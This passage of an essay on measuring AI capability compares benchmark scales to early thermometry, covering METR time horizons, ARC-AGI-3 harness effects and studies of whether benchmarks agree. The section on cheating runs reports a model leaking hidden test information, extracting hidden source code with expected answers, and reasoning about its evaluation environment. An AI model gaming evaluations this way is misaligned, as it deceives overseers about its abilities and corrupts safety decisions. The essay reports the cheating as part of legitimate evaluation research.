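Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between test tasks and real work is large and growing, using figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Models completed tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index points into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, because the companies and METR chose their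 tasks and judged success differently. But if the gap is growing, as the OpenAI data suggest, a constant factor can't correct for it, and the exponential trend in METR's tests does not carry over to office work.

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the scale's intervals. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the data, but the ratio also assumes that a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. A relabelled index that kept the models in the same order could show a larger speed-up or none. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and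 may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine this closely, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Scales defined by what tasks demand

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, gives each AI model a profile of 18 numbers instead of a single score. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model rates every question on every rubric, from 0 up to 5 or more. An AI model's ability on a rubric is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

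Unlike Epoch's difficulties, which Epoch estimates from the models' scores, the ratings do not depend on which AI models took the test. A question rated 4 for reasoning keeps that rating when a stronger model arrives. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were correct about 88% of the time. The ratings also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the other methods they tried.

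This is a harder test than fitting a curve to existing scores, and it helps people decide whether to trust a model with a new kind of task. It does not show whether the levels are equally spaced, so they may give only an order, like the Mohs hardness scale. Someone could renumber the levels without changing their order, adjust the prediction curve to match, and get equally accurate predictions.

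## Whether measures of AI capability agree with one another

Nobody can check Epoch's index or METR's time horizon against true values of capability. But researchers can apply Regnault's test to any measure of AI by changing something about the measurement that ought not to matter and seeing whether the result changes. When Regnault changed the glass in his mercury thermometers, their readings at high temperatures differed by several degrees. The comparable choices in an AI test are the software around the model, the marking rule and the tasks.

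### One benchmark and two harnesses

A harness is the software that supplies an AI model's prompts, tools and memory handling in a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people.

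In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which carry the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

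| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Adapter, though the Adapter's scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to differ.

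OpenAI had already found the likely cause when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support this explanation.

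The harness resembles Regnault's glass, because an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both the model and the harness. The harness also doesn't seem to have a constant effect that a tester could subtract. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, with a slope of 1, better memory handling raised Sol's position by about 1.4 units and Astra's by 3.7 at max effort. This comparison is rough, because Sol and Astra played different sets of games (Sol's were the public ones), and a score near 100% leaves a model's position on the curve very uncertain.

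Unlike a thermometer's glass, memory could reasonably count as part of what is being measured. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to test how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both scores, which Bridgman would have regarded as two quantities with two names. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its products. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy the product, but less suitable for comparing companies, because each company's model would be tested with its own settings.

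People who ignore the distinction can badly misjudge the size of an advance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

Changing the software does not always have such a large effect. METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same tasks with both. METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. The largest proportional change was for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On a newer set of tasks, the horizons of three models each differed by no more than three minutes between the two systems.

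### Runs in which the model cheated

METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single set of runs and differed only in how cheating was treated. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

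| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no results on several of its long tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model.

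The choice of rule also changes the order of the models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Under either of the other rules, Sol is far above both. Regnault's mercury thermometers gave different values for the same temperature difference, but they did not rank a hotter bath below a colder one.

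This case is more like Pouillet's platinum bulb, which let gas through when it was hot, than like thermometers made of different glass. The number of passes depended on cheating as well as ability, just as the pressure in a leaking bulb depends on the leak as well as the temperature. Counting every cheating run as a failure probably underrates the model, because it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

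METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores. In effect, it used the agreement of other measures to decide how to treat a faulty one. That was reasonable, although the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, Sol's developer.

### One model and two sets of tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of models it had already tested. Its report gives the old and new estimates for seven models.

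| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two suites put all seven models in the same order but give different distances between them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was a little more than one doubling beyond GPT-5's on the old suite and a little more than half a doubling beyond it on the new one. Taken alone, the small change in Opus 4.5's own horizon would suggest that the suites are comparable. (METR's later figure for Opus 4.5, 293 minutes, follows a March correction to the curve-fitting.)

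These results resemble those of thermometers made with crystal and ordinary glass, which also put temperatures in the same order but disagreed about the intervals between them. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, because estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

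The test was also fairly lenient, because the suites share 155 tasks, though METR updated 53 of these.

A smaller change, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks in the new suite that are public, had a larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR (2026) did this, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons moved by no more than 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few tasks that involve optimising a piece of machine-learning code, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how far a handful of tasks can move the horizon of a model near the top of the range.

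Reasonable alternatives for the curve relating success to task length also changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In METR (2026), a main author on the original time-horizon paper writes that he still believes its core results but that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

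### Whether benchmarks for the same concept agree

Regnault then compared thermometers filled with different gases. The equivalent for AI is to compare different benchmarks, and psychologists have a standard way to judge the results of such comparisons. Convergent validity means that tests of one concept agree with each other, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other concepts. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske assessed both together by measuring several traits with several methods, which also shows whether tests agree only because they share a method.

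In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Seventeen cover capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

They first removed eight benchmarks that did not rank models reliably. Four were so easy that the best model barely outscored the middle one. On the other four, scores depended on whether the model gave its answer in the expected form. In one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on those questions.

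For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks rank the models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They found that capability benchmarks for the same concept usually ranked models similarly, but apart from summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed about as well as those for the same capability. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly, and for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations were often near zero or negative.

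A second test used individual answers from the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, once with a single ability shared by both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better, as measured by AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC rose with separate abilities.

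| Benchmarks compared | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Safety benchmarks for the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate abilities helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, these benchmarks do not measure "reasoning" and "knowledge" as distinct abilities.

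Comparing how benchmarks rank models can separate concepts that differ, as over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, shows. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so benchmarks that reward the first and benchmarks that penalize the second rank models in nearly opposite orders. Melting ice separates heat from temperature in a similar way, because it absorbs heat without getting warmer. Researchers may need to find a case in which reasoning improves without knowledge, or knowledge without reasoning, before they can tell whether they are one ability or two that have improved together.

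Weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. Bias may cover several kinds of behaviour, and two good benchmarks could each measure a different one. The item-response model also assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, but Desai and colleagues doubt that all of them do.

Shared methods are a more serious problem. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, some check a free answer against an exact text, and others use a language model to mark a free answer. Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement better (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When they distinguished only between marking by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept disappeared.

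Format and concept are hard to separate statistically in this sample, because language models grade most of the refusal benchmarks while the reasoning benchmarks use exact matching or multiple choice. One refusal benchmark uses multiple choice, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of other refusal benchmarks. Similarly, a benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed better with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

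Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. In a typical question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. BBQ accuracy responds to more than bias, just as Wedgwood's clay shrank with time as well as heat. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so an apparent improvement on bias may be partly an improvement in reasoning.

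### One capability or several

If benchmarks for different capabilities rank models alike, there may be only one capability to measure, which is the assumption behind Epoch's index. Researchers usually test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, describes studies that reached different answers. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep, and a more permissive rule yields more factors.

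Zhu tried two kinds of test on the same data, from a leaderboard whose operator tests every model with a single harness. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks are economic ones that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. Zhu analyzed the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve (a configuration is one model at one effort setting).

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own in the structural test. The strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and no second factor was stronger than random data would produce.

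The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77.1% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 80.8%, a small gain that statistical uncertainty does not explain. So a single number loses some predictive information, even though the structural test favours one capability.

I don't think the second result is evidence of a separate economic capability, because the three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. The gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different demands, since a new factor has to stand out strongly from chance but a prediction can improve by a small amount.

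Neither test shows that one underlying ability causes the agreement. Release date accounts for about half of the main factor's variation. Newer models have had more computing power, better data and better training methods, which could improve many unrelated skills at once. If release date explained half of the variation in each of two tests and nothing else connected them, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. The average rank correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, so release date alone probably does not explain it. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for this drop includes zero.

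### Where the comparison with temperature fails

Agreement in rank is much weaker than the agreement Regnault found. His air thermometers gave nearly the same number of degrees, whereas two benchmarks can rank models identically and give very different intervals between them, as mercury and alcohol thermometers can with temperatures. Even if all capability benchmarks agreed on the ranking of every model, researchers would have only an ordinal scale.

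Physicists also had a way to recognise equal temperatures without a scale, because two bodies left in contact come to the same temperature. No such process makes two AI models equally capable or shows that they are. Models can compete directly at chess, but the result compares only how well they play chess.

A thermometer changes the bath it measures only by absorbing a little heat. AI companies, however, can train models on tasks like those in the benchmarks, and some models exploit the test. METR also noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A score can therefore rise because the model has become better at the test rather than at the work the test is supposed to represent.

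This problem is hard to detect by comparing benchmarks if they all reward what is easy to check. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human markers, and most published benchmarks are marked automatically. If these benchmarks agree, the agreement might be what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness, produced by a shared limitation. In its update of November 2026, METR tried some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they measured something that more automatically marked coding problems would have missed.

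The comparison also fails because capability depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A completes 80% of coding tasks and 40% of tasks that need judgement, while model B completes 50% and 60%. On a test with equal numbers of each, A scores 60% and B 55%. If three quarters of the tasks need judgement, A scores 50% and B 57.5%. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, though neither is wrong. The principle of single value, which Regnault could take for granted, applies to capability only after someone has specified the tasks and how much each kind should count.

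Someone who believes in a general capability could reply that unusual mixes of tasks measure it badly. Zhu's dominant factor gives this view some support, and models with profiles as different as A's and B's may be rare. But the reply leaves open which mix is right, and Naam has argued that the tasks in benchmarks are much tidier than real work.

### The case for building scales anyway

Testers have to make some decisions before anyone has a theory of capability. METR had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, which would raise serious safety concerns. It could not measure the model's time horizon well, but it concluded that Sol could not automate the research because other evidence put Sol close to existing models. For a decision like this, it may be enough to know which models are more capable and roughly by how much. Without such measures, testers would have to rely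 on impressions, as furnace workers did when they judged a fire by its colour.

A single score can be informative even if it is imperfect. Zhu's simple average explained most of the variation in benchmarks left out of it, so a buyer who knows only a model's average can make a fair guess about its score on another test of the same general kind. This result doesn't show that the buyer can also predict how well the model will do in an office.

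Using a scale also makes its faults easier to find, as part of what Chang calls self-correction. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score of 7.8% seemed too low for a model that had solved difficult problems in mathematics. METR found a curve-fitting mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow and so raised recent models' 50% horizons. Correcting it lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%.

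Lewis makes the best objection, which is that treating a scale as more than an ordering encourages claims about how fast AI is improving that the evidence cannot support, and that a curve on a graph is more persuasive than the warnings underneath it. This is a good reason to be careful with intervals between scores, but not to stop measuring. Testers can publish the harness, the marking rule and the effect of changing the tasks alongside each score, as ARC Prize and METR have begun to do.

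Developers can run the same checks on a new benchmark before people rely on it. Desai and colleagues have released the answers of the models they tested, so a developer can test some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks the new one agrees with. Zhu proposes a further check that uses only published scores and release dates. The developer removes the trend with release date, sees whether the new benchmark forms a separate factor, and then tests whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. A benchmark that fails both tests probably measures the general progress of AI models, as existing benchmarks already do.
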